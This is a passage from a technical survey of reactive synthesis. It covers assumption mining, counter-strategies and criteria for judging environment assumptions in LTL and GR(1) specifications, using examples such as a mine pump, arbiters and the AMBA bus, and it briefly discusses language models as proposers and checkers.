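If the model judged a specification unrealizable, the prompt required it to write a design for the environment, with the inputs and outputs swapped, because the claim alone would prove nothing. The model checker then had to confirm that this design satisfies all the assumptions and still forces a violation, whatever the system does. A design that passes is a counter-strategy, which proves that the specification is unrealizable as conclusively as the game algorithm would. Of the 1,392 problems that GPT-5.5 solved at once, 752 were unrealizable.

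The method works because checking a proposed strategy takes far less work than finding one by exhaustive calculation. But it is not guaranteed to reach an answer, and when the model fails, the engineer learns nothing about whether the specification is realizable. The model may even have solved some of the 119 problems counted as unsolved, with answers that the model checker could not confirm within its ten-minute limit.

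Being able to test unrestricted LTL may help with hidden assumptions mainly by giving engineers less reason to leave out those that are hard to express. Maoz and Ringert, for example, left out a reasonable assumption about their forklift because it was too complicated to write in GR(1).

*Natural Synthesis* also describes an experiment with 57 specifications written in plain English. Another reasoning model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, translated each one into formulas and then wrote a design. On average, 33.7 designs satisfied the model's own formulas, but the checker could confirm only 25.7 of these against the original formulas. The other eight were proved correct only for the model's reading of the task.

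### Assumptions that the test cannot detect

The same limitation applies to formulas written by people. The mine-pump specification with the no-overlap assumption passes the test even if the drainage assumption is missing. Its two rules concern only the pump and don't require the water to fall, so no stated guarantee depends on drainage.

Adding the goal that high water must always eventually clear makes the specification unrealizable without the drainage assumption. The environment can now win by keeping the water high, since nothing the controller does affects the water level. The new goal is an unrealizable core by itself. The drainage assumption was previously a domain assumption that the test could not detect, but it is now a realizability assumption. Restoring it makes the specification realizable again, because high water starts the pump, the no-overlap assumption excludes methane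 while the water stays high, and two steps of pumping clear the water.

Georgescu and colleagues add the same goal and find that they need a further assumption about methane. They call the specification unrealizable under the original assumptions, because endless methane would keep the pump off. But this is true only once the no-overlap assumption has gone. While it holds, endless methane also means that the water is never high. Without it, and with the weakened high-water rule, the environment can keep both methane and high water in the mine forever. They therefore assume:

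```
GF (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane)
```

This means that there will always be another gas-free interval at least two steps long. Single gas-free steps would not be enough, because each would allow only one step of pumping before the methane rule turned the pump off again, and the drainage assumption requires two consecutive steps of pumping.

The assumptions that the test can reveal therefore depend on the guarantees:

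| Guarantees | Assumptions needed to pass the test |
|---|---|
| The two original pump rules | No overlap |
| The two original rules, and high water always eventually clears | No overlap; drainage |
| The methane rule, the weakened high-water rule, and high water always eventually clears | Drainage; gas-free intervals |

Georgescu and colleagues see an advantage in how such tests expose the liveness assumptions instead of leaving them implicit in the controller. The tests exposed them here because Georgescu and colleagues had written a guarantee about the water. But under Jackson and Zave's rules, a specification constrains only what the machine controls, which here is the pump. Testing such a specification by itself will reveal conflicts between its rules, but not the facts that connect the pump to a dry mine. To expose those facts, an engineer has to use the requirement R as the guarantee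 and the domain knowledge K as the assumptions. The test then determines whether any machine behaviour S, together with K, entails R.

Even the goal about the water is incomplete, because "eventually" sets no time limit and a mine can flood while the controller waits for a gas-free interval. The version of the pump in *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* has a deadline instead. If the deadline is shorter than the longest methane leak plus the time needed to drain the water, the environment can win by starting a long leak just as the water rises, and the specification fails the test. But a danger that no guarantee covers, such as the pump overheating when it runs dry, does not affect the result.

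## Deriving missing assumptions from a failed test

A counter-strategy is a concrete plan, so a program can search for an assumption that forbids part of it. In the mine pump without its no-overlap assumption, the environment wins by bringing high water and methane together at step 0. Any of these three assumptions would prevent that:

```
G (¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)     (high water and methane never coincide)
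G ¬methane                    (the mine never has gas)
G ¬highwater                  (the mine never has high water)
```

All three formulas make the specification realizable. The first is the missing assumption, while the third describes a mine that needs no pump. The automatic search for such formulas is called assumption mining. Because a realizability test would accept all three, mining methods differ mainly in which candidates they generate and how much of the choice they leave to a person.

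In 2008, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann derived missing assumptions directly from the game. Their method expresses the assumptions as an automaton, which may not correspond to any LTL formula and can be hard to understand, as Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) point out in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*. Later methods search for formulas that an engineer can read.

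### Filling in templates

Wenchao Li, Lili Dworkin and Sanjit Seshia published one such method in 2011, in *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis*. The user supplies templates, which are formulas with blanks, such as `GF ?` or `G (? → X ?)`. A signal or its negation can go in each blank. The algorithm then works in a loop:

1. Test whether the specification is realizable. If it is, stop. If not, compute a counter-strategy.
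2. Fill the blanks in the templates with signals to produce candidate assumptions.
3. Keep a candidate that rules out the counter-strategy, fits the user's example traces and is consistent with the assumptions already in the specification.
4. Add it to the specification and go back to step 1.

A candidate assumption rules out the counter-strategy if the environment cannot follow it without violating the assumption. The consistency check is needed because contradictory assumptions would make any specification realizable. A specification that is realizable only for this reason is called vacuously realizable.

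The example traces record environment behaviour that the system should be able to handle, and they are the loop's only evidence about the real environment. A finite trace can refute a `G` candidate (a safety property) but never a `GF` candidate (a liveness property).

*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* goes further by learning whole specifications, including assumptions, from traces. Its formulas under `G` relate signals only within a single step, so they could express the no-overlap assumption but not a rule about the order of events.

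### A worked example

Li, Dworkin and Seshia illustrate the loop with an arbiter that has two inputs, `request` and `cancel`, and two outputs, `grant` and `valid`. The specification starts with no assumptions and four guarantees, which Alur and colleagues restate:

```
G (request → X F grant)              (a grant follows every request)
G ((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant)      (no grant right after a cancel or a grant)
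G (cancel → ¬valid)                  (nothing is valid during a cancel)
GF (grant ∧ valid)                   (valid grants keep occurring)
```

A valid grant needs two consecutive steps without a cancel, because the second guarantee forbids a grant just after a cancel and the third prevents a grant from being valid during one. The environment therefore wins if it can stop such pairs of steps from recurring.

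The route that the loop takes depends on the templates and on which candidate it keeps. Worked by hand with the templates `GF ?`, `G (? → X ?)` and `G (? ∨ ?)`, one possible route takes four rounds:

| Round | How the environment wins | Assumption added | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps `request` and `cancel` on forever | `GF ¬request` | Requesting without a break |
| 2 | It keeps `cancel` on forever but turns `request` off every third step | `GF ¬cancel` | Cancelling without a break |
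| 3 | It turns both signals on together at every other step | `G (¬request → X ¬cancel)` | Cancelling right after a step with no request |
| 4 | It alternates, with only `cancel` on at one step and only `request` on at the next | `G (request ∨ ¬cancel)` | Cancelling while there is no request |

In rounds 3 and 4, the environment repeatedly stops cancelling, as the second assumption requires, but only for one step at a time. After round 4 this no longer works, because whenever `request` is off, `cancel` must be off at that step and the next. The first assumption ensures that `request` is repeatedly off. Each time, the arbiter can issue a valid grant at the second of the two steps, unless it issued one at the first.

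The second assumption is now redundant, because it follows from the first and the fourth. The loop could not have detected this when it added the formula in round 2. The other three together are one of the repairs that Alur and colleagues obtained for this arbiter with a different method.

Even those three assumptions exclude more behavior than necessary. The arbiter needs only `GF (¬cancel ∧ X ¬cancel)`, which requires two consecutive cancel-free steps to occur infinitely often, regardless of requests. The mined assumptions also forbid a client to cancel when no request is on, yet a client might well drop its request and signal a cancel at the same step. If the user had supplied a trace of such a client, it would have eliminated the fourth assumption, and supplying the template `GF (? ∧ X ?)` could have produced the simpler assumption after one round.

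Another repair that Alur and colleagues report for this arbiter is worse:

```
G (¬request ∨ ¬cancel)  ∧  G (request ∨ ¬cancel)
```

The first half rules out cancelling during a request, and the second rules out cancelling when there is no request. Each might pass as a rule for well-behaved clients, but together they mean that nobody ever cancels. The specification becomes realizable because one of its two inputs is never used.

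### Tests with a deleted assumption

Researchers test a mining method by deleting an assumption from a specification known to be realizable and looking at what the method puts in its place. Li, Dworkin and Seshia did this with the arbiter for AMBA, a bus designed by ARM to connect devices on a chip. Later researchers repeated the test with other methods.

A replacement assumption can be stronger than the deleted one. It still makes the specification realizable, but it excludes some environments in which the original system would have worked, so the guarantee covers fewer situations than before.

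Deleting an assumption makes a clean test because the right answer is known, but recovering that assumption is easier than the problem engineers face. The deleted formula used signals already in the specification, and the loop can recover it exactly only if the template list contains its form. An engineer who has overlooked a fact about the environment may not have created a signal for it or thought of a template that fits.

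### Reading candidates off the counter-strategy

Alur and colleagues replace the user's templates with patterns that a program finds in the counter-strategy. They treat the counter-strategy as a graph, ignore the signals and use standard graph searches to find facts that hold on every path through it. They then put the signals back and negate the result, which gives an assumption that the counter-strategy always violates.

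The counter-strategy from round 2 has four states, which Alur and colleagues number S0 to S3. The environment goes through them in order and then cycles through S1, S2 and S3 forever. It keeps `cancel` on throughout and turns `request` off only in S2. The search for patterns gives results of three kinds:

| True of every path | With the signals put back | Negated, as a candidate assumption |
|---|---|---|
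| The path eventually stays within S1, S2 and S3 | `FG cancel` | `GF ¬cancel` |
| The path reaches S2 at some point | `F (cancel ∧ ¬request)` | `G (¬cancel ∨ request)` |
| The path goes from S1 to S2 at some point | `F ((cancel ∧ request) ∧ X (cancel ∧ ¬request))` | `G ((cancel ∧ request) → X (¬cancel ∨ request))` |

The user no longer writes templates but still chooses which signals may appear in each kind of assumption. Leaving signals out makes the formulas shorter and stronger. If the user allows only `cancel` in the second row, the candidate becomes `G ¬cancel`, which means nobody may ever cancel. For the chosen signals, the method produces the weakest assumption of each form that rules out the counter-strategy.

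With templates, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of signals that the user allows, and most of them do nothing to stop the counter-strategy. With patterns, the shape of the counter-strategy sets the maximum. The difference is visible on the three-floor lift, which cannot keep visiting every floor if nobody presses a button. A template with three blanks gives eight candidates for the three buttons, only one of which rules out the counter-strategy. The pattern method generated three. It discarded one for contradicting the existing assumptions, and the other two were repairs:

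```
GF (b1 ∨ b2 ∨ b3)                               (someone keeps pressing a button)
G ((¬b1 ∧ ¬b2 ∧ ¬b3) → X (b1 ∨ b2 ∨ b3))        (someone presses a button after every idle step)
```

Alur and colleagues consider the first more reasonable. The second would forbid the building to be quiet for two steps in a row.

For the AMBA bus, they deleted the assumption `GF HREADY`, which means that the device receiving data always eventually reports that it has finished. Their program recovered it from one counter-strategy with five states, after generating five candidates. But they had restricted the program's `GF` assumptions to the signal `HREADY`, so the correct answer was the only sensible one of that kind it could form. The other repairs included a pair of formulas that forbid one of the devices from requesting the bus after the first step.

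The program searches combinations of candidate assumptions breadth-first, trying each one alone, then every pair, and so on up to a depth that the user sets. Any repair it returns makes the specification realizable, but it may miss repairs beyond that depth.

### Letting the contradiction pick the signals

Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016) see the choice of signals as the weak point, because the user has to guess what is causing the problem. In *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, they automate the choice with Craig interpolation, a technique from classical logic. If two formulas contradict each other, an interpolant is a third formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only signals that appear in both. It can explain why the two cannot both be true.

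In their method, the first formula describes the environment's behaviour in a counter-strategy, and the second consists of the guarantees in an unrealizable core. They demonstrate it on a simpler arbiter, which has the assumption `GF ¬request` and only the last two of the four guarantees above. The environment wins by keeping `cancel` on while switching `request` on and off. Because `request` does not appear in the guarantees, it cannot appear in the interpolant, which states only that `cancel` is always on. Adding the negation, `GF ¬cancel`, as an assumption is enough for this arbiter because it has no rule against a grant directly after a cancel.

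The first interpolation can fail to produce a useful assumption. For the lift, the interpolant is only that nobody is pressing a button at the start. Its negation, that somebody is, contradicts an existing assumption and makes the specification vacuously realizable. Cavezza and Alrajeh therefore "unroll" the counter-strategy, writing out its loop once more as separate steps, and interpolate again. This yields the same two repairs that the pattern method found, along with the contradictory assumption.

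They compared the two methods on six specifications, running each for up to 24 hours. Three were versions of the AMBA arbiter without the `HREADY` assumption, for two, four and eight devices that can start a transfer. The other three were for robots: one that sorts Lego pieces by colour, one that balances itself and one with a humanoid shape. To represent a user with no idea which signals matter, they gave the pattern method five random selections of signals at every step. They then counted how many of the candidates resolved the unrealizable core that they were meant to resolve:

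| Specification | Interpolation | Patterns with random signals |
|---|---|---|
| AMBA, two devices | 88.17% | 5.48% |
| AMBA, four devices | 100% | 1.03% |
| AMBA, eight devices | 100% | 0.39% |
| Colour-sorting robot | 45.09% | 1.6% |
| Self-balancing robot | 100% | 80.5% |
| Humanoid robot | 100% | 100% |

With random signals, the pattern method found no repair in 24 hours for the colour-sorting robot or for the largest AMBA version, which has 55 signals and 157 guarantees. In the first four specifications, over 15% of the candidates from interpolation were complete repairs, compared with almost none from the pattern method.

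For the last two specifications, however, the pattern method found more repairs, with 873 for the self-balancing robot and 43 for the humanoid, compared with two and three for interpolation. It ran for the full day, while interpolation finished in under ten seconds. Choosing signals at random works well when there are few to choose from, and a longer list of repairs may contain an assumption that suits the real robot better than any that interpolation found. The comparison also doesn't show how the pattern method would perform with an engineer choosing the signals, as its inventors intended.

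Cavezza and Alrajeh can translate an interpolant back into GR(1) assumptions only if the interpolant separates into conditions on individual steps. Otherwise, their program abandons that branch of the search. They prove that the search always ends, but in the worst case its depth grows doubly exponentially with the number of signals.

### Symbolic repair

Both of these methods work through a counter-strategy state by state, which becomes slow when there are thousands of states. In *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019) avoid this by working symbolically, on whole sets of states at once. The first of their two algorithms derives assumptions from the compact form of counter-strategy that Kuvent and colleagues introduced in 2017. It can suggest many different repairs, but it is incomplete, so it may find none even when one exists. The second works directly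 from the specification, without a counter-strategy. It is complete but suggests only one repair.

Maoz and colleagues report that both algorithms are faster and scale better than earlier solutions. Completeness is of limited help in finding hidden assumptions, because it guarantees only that the engineer gets an answer, which could be `G ¬highwater`. An engineer with only one suggestion has nothing to compare it with, so the incomplete algorithm may be more useful to someone who knows the mine and can recognise the right assumption in a list.

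### Mining from a failed consistency check

Ye and Ruess (2024) build assumption mining into a synthesis tool that does not solve a game. The specifications in *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* consist of rules in a style common in industry, such as "when T happens, the system shall do A until R". Because the rules have such a limited form, the tool can build a small machine for each one separately and then check whether the machines ever require conflicting outputs. This check takes time polynomial in the length of the specification, whereas the GR(1) test takes time polynomial in the number of states.

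If the check fails, the conflicting formula is the raw material for an assumption. The smallest example has one input, `a`, and one output, `b`:

```
G (a → X b)        (b follows a)
G (b → X ¬b)       (b never holds twice in a row)
```

If `a` holds at two steps in a row, the first rule requires `b` at the step after each, which the second rule forbids. Since `b` can only come from an earlier `a`, the tool replaces `b` with that earlier `a` in the second rule. This leaves a condition on the input alone, from which the tool obtains the assumption `G (a → X ¬a)`. In larger cases, the tool first tests whether the other signals determine the value of a particular signal. If they do, it uses interpolation to extract that signal's definition.

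Their case study is a factory cell in which one robot arm takes metal blanks from a belt and puts them into a press, and a second arm moves the pressed items to another belt. Five requirements in English became 13 formulas, which turned out to be unrealizable. The tool mined four assumptions, and Ye and Ruess rejected another candidate because it made the specification vacuously realizable. In words, the four are:

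- After a blank arrives, no item counts as picked up until the first arm is at the belt.
- After the press has finished, no item counts as picked up until the second arm is at the press.
- Once an arm holds a pressed item, the second arm does not return to the press until it has reached the deposit belt.
- A pressed item that an arm has picked up will eventually no longer be in its grip.

An engineer would probably take these for granted about the cell, so they are good examples of hidden assumptions. But the last two also depend on the controller, since the arm reaches the deposit belt only if the controller drives it there and releases the item only if the controller commands it to. Conner and colleagues warn in general that an assumption can depend on what the controller does. The tool treats the arm's position as an ordinary input, so its formulas do not include the motors.

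This is a single case study, without a comparison to other methods. Ye and Ruess say that more experience is needed to decide when to strengthen the assumptions and when to weaken the guarantees.

### What a person still has to know

The later methods no longer require the engineer to supply templates, example traces or a selection of signals before the search begins. But each of these inputs let the engineer tell the program something about the real environment. Without them, the engineer has to apply that knowledge after the search, when choosing among the finished repairs or deciding whether to accept the only one.

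The methods in this line of work can derive assumptions only about signals they are given. The ground spoiler logic at Warsaw received landing gear load and wheel speed. A mining program could have derived the assumption that both main legs bear enough weight soon after touchdown, or that the wheels always spin up. It could not have derived the assumption that the runway is dry or the tailwind is below 10 knots, because the logic had no signals for either. To find those conditions, an engineer would have had to read the mined formula and ask what could make it false.

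### Language models as proposers

A language model could supply some of this background knowledge. The pump's signals are named `highwater` and `methane`, so a model trained on text about mining could presumably flag `G ¬highwater` as a useless assumption for a pump. A solver could then check that the assumptions the model proposes are consistent and make the specification realizable. The closest published work combines language models and solvers in this way, but for related problems rather than for unrealizable specifications.

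The most common of these problems is finding invariants, which are conditions that stay true throughout a program's or circuit's operation. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a system named LaM4Inv, in which a language model proposes invariants for a loop in a program. A solver checks each one, and the system combines the usable parts into new candidates for the solver to check. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a similar system for circuits, which also returns the solver's counterexamples to the model so it can revise its proposal. The first review suggests that the approach could be adapted to infer parts of a specification.

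This would remove an important safeguard. The solver can prove that an invariant proposed by a model is true of the program, so a wrong guess does no harm. But if the model proposes an environment assumption, the solver can prove only that the assumption would be sufficient. It cannot determine whether methane and high water ever coincide in the mine, so a plausible-sounding but false answer would pass every check.

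Preconditions are closer to environment assumptions. A precondition states what must be true of a program's inputs for the program to work, so it restricts the caller. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) tests whether language models can infer both preconditions and conditions on the output from a description in ordinary language. Depending on the model, 73.6% to 89.0% of first attempts were correct on a set of test cases, and 66.7% to 81.1% passed a soundness check by a program verifier. The tasks were small programming exercises, whose descriptions usually indicate what the inputs look like.

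Language models, like people, leave out assumptions. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares formal requirements written by a language model with reference versions. In two of the problem cases, the model misinterpreted the requirement, and in two others, its version lacked necessary assumptions.

*INPROVF* (2025) combines language models with formal methods to repair robot controllers after an assumption has failed in use. In one of its examples, the description of the robot's task omits the constraint that an object cannot be in two places at once, which the full GR(1) specification has to include. Hardly anyone would think to write this down, but a language model should easily produce it if asked for facts about objects.

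A model can apply domain knowledge only if the signals have meaningful names. *Natural Synthesis* deliberately withheld names and comments, which suited its test of whether a model can construct a system or a counter-strategy. But a model given only anonymous signals has no more basis than a template program for choosing "high water and methane never coincide" over "the water is never high".

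## Judging a proposed assumption

Mining programs reject contradictory assumptions because these would make any specification realizable. Brenguier (2016), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, points out that assuming the specification itself will hold is another trivial repair. If the engineers assume that the pump obeys both its rules, every controller counts as correct, even one that never switches the pump on.

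Both repairs pass a realizability test, so choosing between them requires other criteria. The oldest is that an assumption should restrict the environment as little as possible. Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2008 that this is hard to define precisely.

### Six candidates for one arbiter

Their example, simplified from a hardware specification that they had found particularly difficult to analyse, is the request-and-cancel arbiter with only the first two of its four guarantees:

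```
G (request → X F grant)              (a grant follows every request)
G ((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant)      (no grant right after a cancel or a grant)
```

No arbiter can meet both, because the environment can cancel at every step and so keep `grant` off forever. The arbiter needs the cancelling to stop at some point, if only for one step. Chatterjee and colleagues consider six formulas that might express this, of which five are short:

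| Candidate assumption | Sufficient? | What it needlessly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| `G ¬cancel` | Yes | All cancelling |
| `GF ¬cancel` | Yes | Endless cancelling when nobody has made a request |
| `G (request → F ¬cancel)` | No | (It permits too much) |
| `G (request → X F ¬cancel)` | Yes | Endless cancelling after the arbiter has answered every request |
| `G (request → X F (¬cancel ∨ grant))` | Yes | Endless cancelling after the arbiter has broken a rule |

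An assumption is "sufficient" if it makes the specification realizable. Each sufficient assumption in the table is weaker than the sufficient ones above it, meaning that it permits everything they permit and more. The strongest, `G ¬cancel`, leads to an arbiter that ignores the cancel signal.

The insufficient candidate, `G (request → F ¬cancel)`, looks harmless and differs from the formula below it by a single `X`. But `F` includes the present, so a client that requests without cancelling has already satisfied the assumption at that step, whereas the arbiter can answer one step later at the earliest. Chatterjee and colleagues show what goes wrong if the arbiter has to set its output before it reads the inputs of the same step:

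1. At step 0, the arbiter leaves `grant` off, and the environment sends a request without a cancel.
2. At step 1, the arbiter must decide whether to grant before it sees the new inputs.
3. If it grants, the environment sends a second request without a cancel, and then cancels at every later step. The arbiter may not grant at step 2, because it has just granted, or after that, because of the cancels. The second request never gets an answer.
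4. If it holds back, the environment cancels from step 1 onwards, and the first request never gets an answer.

In both cases, every request came at a cancel-free step, so the environment satisfied the assumption. The arbiter would still fail if it read the inputs first. The environment could keep requesting without cancelling until the arbiter grants, and then cancel forever. The last request would arrive at the same step as the grant, and only a later grant could answer it.

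The extra `X` solves the problem by requiring a cancel-free step after the request. Chatterjee and colleagues note that infinitely many other sufficient assumptions lie between these two formulas.

Their sixth candidate also frees the environment once the arbiter has broken a rule. It uses the operator `W` ("weak until"), where `p W q` means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. If D stands for `request → X F (¬cancel ∨ grant)`, the formula is:

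```
D W (D ∧ (cancel ∨ grant) ∧ X grant)
```

The environment must satisfy D until the arbiter issues a grant immediately after a cancel or another grant, and is unconstrained from then on. This is the weakest sufficient assumption of the six, but also the hardest to read. Dropping the `X` from D makes the assumption insufficient again.

### Building an assumption from the game

Chatterjee and colleagues also give a two-step algorithm that works on the graph of the game and needs no list of candidate formulas.

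In the first step, a program finds all the states from which the system and environment could still fulfil the specification by cooperating. It then forbids every environment move that leaves these states, because after such a move they could not fulfil it even by cooperating. In the earlier example, where `b` must follow every `a` but never hold twice in a row, the program forbids the environment from sending `a` while `b` is on.

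The second step requires some of the remaining moves to be fair, meaning that if the environment gets infinitely many chances to make such a move, it must make that move infinitely often. The program starts by requiring this of every environment move, then drops the requirements one at a time as long as the system can still win. To check whether the system can still win, the program treats the environment's choices as random wherever fairness is required, because a random choice repeated infinitely often will, with probability 1, select every option infinitely often.

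The program stops when it cannot drop any remaining requirement, but a different order of dropping them might have left fewer. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm does it quickly in every case.

The first step forbids nothing in the arbiter example, because a cancel delays a grant but never rules it out permanently. The second step yields an assumption weaker than `GF ¬cancel` and stronger than the sixth candidate. Chatterjee and colleagues found no LTL formula for this assumption, but they synthesized a working arbiter from it.

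### Why there may be no weakest assumption

Some specifications have no single weakest sufficient assumption, as a counterexample from Chatterjee and colleagues shows. Suppose a controller must either keep a lamp on until signal 1 arrives or keep it off until signal 2 arrives. Assuming that signal 1 will eventually arrive is sufficient, because the controller can keep the lamp on. Assuming that signal 2 will eventually arrive is also sufficient, because the controller can keep the lamp off. A single weakest assumption would have to permit everything that either of these permits. It would then allow an environment that sends only one of the signals, and the controller would have to set the lamp without knowing which one will come.

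Brenguier shows that there can be infinitely many assumptions that nobody can weaken further. In one example, the first time a controller sends a certain signal, a particular input must follow at the next step. Assuming that the input comes at step 5 is sufficient, since the controller can wait until step 4 to send its signal. Assuming that it comes at step 6, or at any later step, also works. None of these assumptions is weaker than another.

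Brenguier calls an assumption optimal if it is sufficient and no strictly weaker assumption of the same kind is sufficient. Among assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the system does, the optimal ones correspond exactly to the system's admissible strategies. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against some. Choosing an optimal assumption therefore amounts to choosing a sensible way for the system to behave. A program can find an admissible strategy first and then work out the assumption under which that strategy succeeds.

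For example, a sender on an unreliable network must repeat each packet until it receives an acknowledgement, and only then send the next. This specification is unrealizable because the network might lose everything from some point on. The admissible strategy is to keep resending, and the matching assumption is that a packet sent again and again will eventually be acknowledged. An engineer might have started with a stronger assumption, that the network never loses two packets in a row. The resulting guarantee would not cover a network that loses three in a row even once. Brenguier's method can widen such an assumption until it is optimal.

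Which assumption makes sense also depends on the environment. The specification `out U in` requires the output to stay on until the input comes on, and the input to come on eventually. One sufficient assumption is `F out ↔ F in`, which means that the input comes on at some point if and only if the output does. An environment that observes the system can satisfy this assumption. But inputs read from a file saved before the system started cannot respond to the system, and for that case Brenguier recommends `F in` instead. The formulas do not show whether the inputs come from such a file.

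### Comparing assumptions when neither is weaker

The usual test for weakness is logical implication, which gives no answer for pairs such as `G ¬methane` and `G ¬highwater`. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, propose a number instead. They use the Hausdorff dimension, a concept from the geometry of fractals, which here measures how fast the number of permitted behaviours grows with their length. For a safety assumption it is:

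```
dimension = the limit, as n grows, of (1/n) · log_r N(n)

N(n) = the number of permitted behaviours of n steps
r    = the number of possible signal combinations at each step
```

In the paper's simplest example, three signals `a`, `b` and `c` allow 8 combinations per step. `G (a ∧ b)` permits two of them and `G c` permits four, so their dimensions are 1/3 and 2/3. By this measure, `G c` is weaker, although neither formula implies the other.

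The same calculation for the mine pump, which also has three signals, gives 0.86 for the no-overlap assumption and 0.67 for both `G ¬methane` and `G ¬highwater`. The no-overlap assumption, which an engineer would probably prefer, therefore ranks first. However, the measure depends only on how many combinations each formula permits, so the other two assumptions score the same even though a mine that never floods needs no pump.

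Some assumptions restrict only the long run. `FG a`, for example, means that `a` eventually stays on forever. It permits any finite beginning, so counting beginnings would make it look like no restriction at all. The Hausdorff dimension depends only on what remains possible in the long run. However, Cavezza and colleagues can guarantee only for certain classes of formulas that a strictly weaker assumption has a higher dimension.

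### Sufficient, implementable and permissive

Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, stop looking for the smallest or weakest assumption. They accept any assumption that passes three tests:

| Test | Definition | An assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The system can meet the specification against every environment that keeps the assumption | `G (request → F ¬cancel)` for the arbiter |
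| Implementable | The environment can keep the assumption whatever the system does | `F out` for the specification `out U in` |
| Permissive | Every behaviour that meets the specification also satisfies the assumption | `GF ¬cancel` for the arbiter |

`F out` is sufficient only because the system can make the assumption false by keeping its output off forever, and then it no longer has to meet its specification. To exclude this kind of trick, Chatterjee and colleagues had already required assumptions to be implementable.

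`GF ¬cancel` is not permissive, because a run with a cancel at every step and no requests meets both of the arbiter's guarantees but violates the assumption. `G ¬cancel` and `G (request → X F ¬cancel)` are not permissive either, for similar reasons. For an arbiter that starts with no request waiting, `G (request → X F (¬cancel ∨ grant))` passes all three tests. It is permissive because any run that meets the first guarantee has a grant after every request.

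Anand and colleagues want permissive assumptions because the environment may be another program that somebody still has to design, with a goal of its own. In one of their examples, the system's goal is for the game to settle in a pair of states, A and B, and the environment's goal is for it to settle in A alone. For the system to reach its goal, it is enough to assume either that the environment eventually stops making the move that leaves the pair, or that an environment that keeps returning to A also keeps moving on to B. The second assumption rules out staying in A forever, so the environment cannot satisfy it and reach its own goal, even though that goal is compatible with the system's.

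Their algorithm builds assumptions from three templates, which restrict the environment's moves in the game:

- A safety template forbids a move altogether.
- A co-liveness template allows a move only finitely many times.
- A live group template covers a set of moves. If the environment has the chance to make one of them infinitely often, it must make at least one of them infinitely often.

For the most general specifications, a live group may apply only if certain states keep recurring. Chatterjee and colleagues have no equivalent of the co-liveness template, and they can require fairness only of individual moves. If either of two moves would help the system, they have to require both, or require one and thereby rule out an environment that relies on the other.

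The algorithm takes time proportional to at most *n*⁴ for a game with *n* states. Anand and colleagues avoid the NP-hard problem because they do not minimise the assumption. This lets them find where cooperation is necessary by solving games in which the players cooperate, which is easier. But *n* can itself be doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula.

They compared their program, SImPA, with GIST, an earlier tool based on Chatterjee and colleagues' method. The original GIST was no longer available, so they wrote it again, with a change that made it faster. On 230 games from the reactive synthesis competition, with a limit of one hour each, the results were:

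| | SImPA | GIST (rewritten) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 64.8 seconds | 1,079 seconds |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 59 |
| Finished without a sufficient assumption | 0 | 20 |

SImPA was faster on every game. It also found an assumption for a well-known two-client arbiter in a hundredth of a second. Experts had long used a handwritten assumption for this arbiter, under which a client may not withdraw a request before the arbiter grants it, and a client that holds the resource must eventually release it. SImPA's assumption is similar but more permissive. In some situations where the handwritten version allows the clients a single move, SImPA's requires only that they make it eventually.

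### Assumptions as sets of strategies

So far, an assumption has meant a set of behaviours, or traces, that satisfy some formula. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues argue in *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* that it should be a non-empty set of environment strategies. Like the system, the environment has to act without knowing the future, and some formulas permit traces that no environment could produce while guaranteeing that it would keep the assumption.

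In one of their examples, the system controls `x` and the environment controls `y`:

```
(F x) → (G y)      (if x ever happens, y holds at every step)
```

`x` could stand for a request to see a logbook and `y` for making an entry. A trace with no requests and no entries satisfies the formula. But an environment that must guarantee the formula has to make an entry at every step, since the system might ask for the logbook at any time. Aminof and colleagues call the set of traces that such an environment can produce the core of the assumption, and here the core is `G y`.

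An assumption is proper if it equals its core and at least one trace satisfies it. This is stricter than implementability. For example, the environment can implement `(F x) → (G y)` by always making `y` true, but the formula is not proper. A satisfiable formula that mentions only the environment's signals is always proper. But two proper assumptions may not be proper together. The environment can promise to copy the system's first output or to keep its own first signal off, but it cannot promise both, because the system may turn its output on. An engineer who adds several mined assumptions therefore has to check them together.

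Aminof and colleagues concede that the distinction makes no practical difference to ordinary synthesis. If the environment can keep an assumption, a winning system exists under one view exactly when it exists under the other. The distinction matters when the system cannot see what the environment does. They illustrate this with a version of matching pennies, in which the environment secretly shows heads or tails and the system then guesses which. The assumption is that either the environment shows heads or the system's guess is wrong. Because the environment moves first, it can be certain of keeping the assumption only by showing heads, so the system should guess heads. If the assumption is only a set of traces, that set includes one in which the environment shows tails and the system wrongly guesses heads. No guess is then guaranteed to succeed, and the synthesis program finds no solution.

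Later work extends this view to several agents. *LTL Synthesis Under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) lets one agent make a separate assumption about each of its peers, and shows that synthesis is no more complex than in the standard case. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues) also allows assumptions about what other agents assume. In its setting, a manager specifies each agent's goal, what the agent assumes about the others and what the others really aim for. In one example, an agent relies on a peer to pursue one goal while the peer pursues another. The notation can represent a false assumption, but only if the manager already knows that it is false.

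### Whether the assumption is true

The main objection to all these criteria is that they compare an assumption only with the specification or with other assumptions, so none of them depends on whether it is true. Chatterjee and colleagues write that they derive assumptions "from the specification alone", and the specification contains no evidence about the environment beyond what its author put in.

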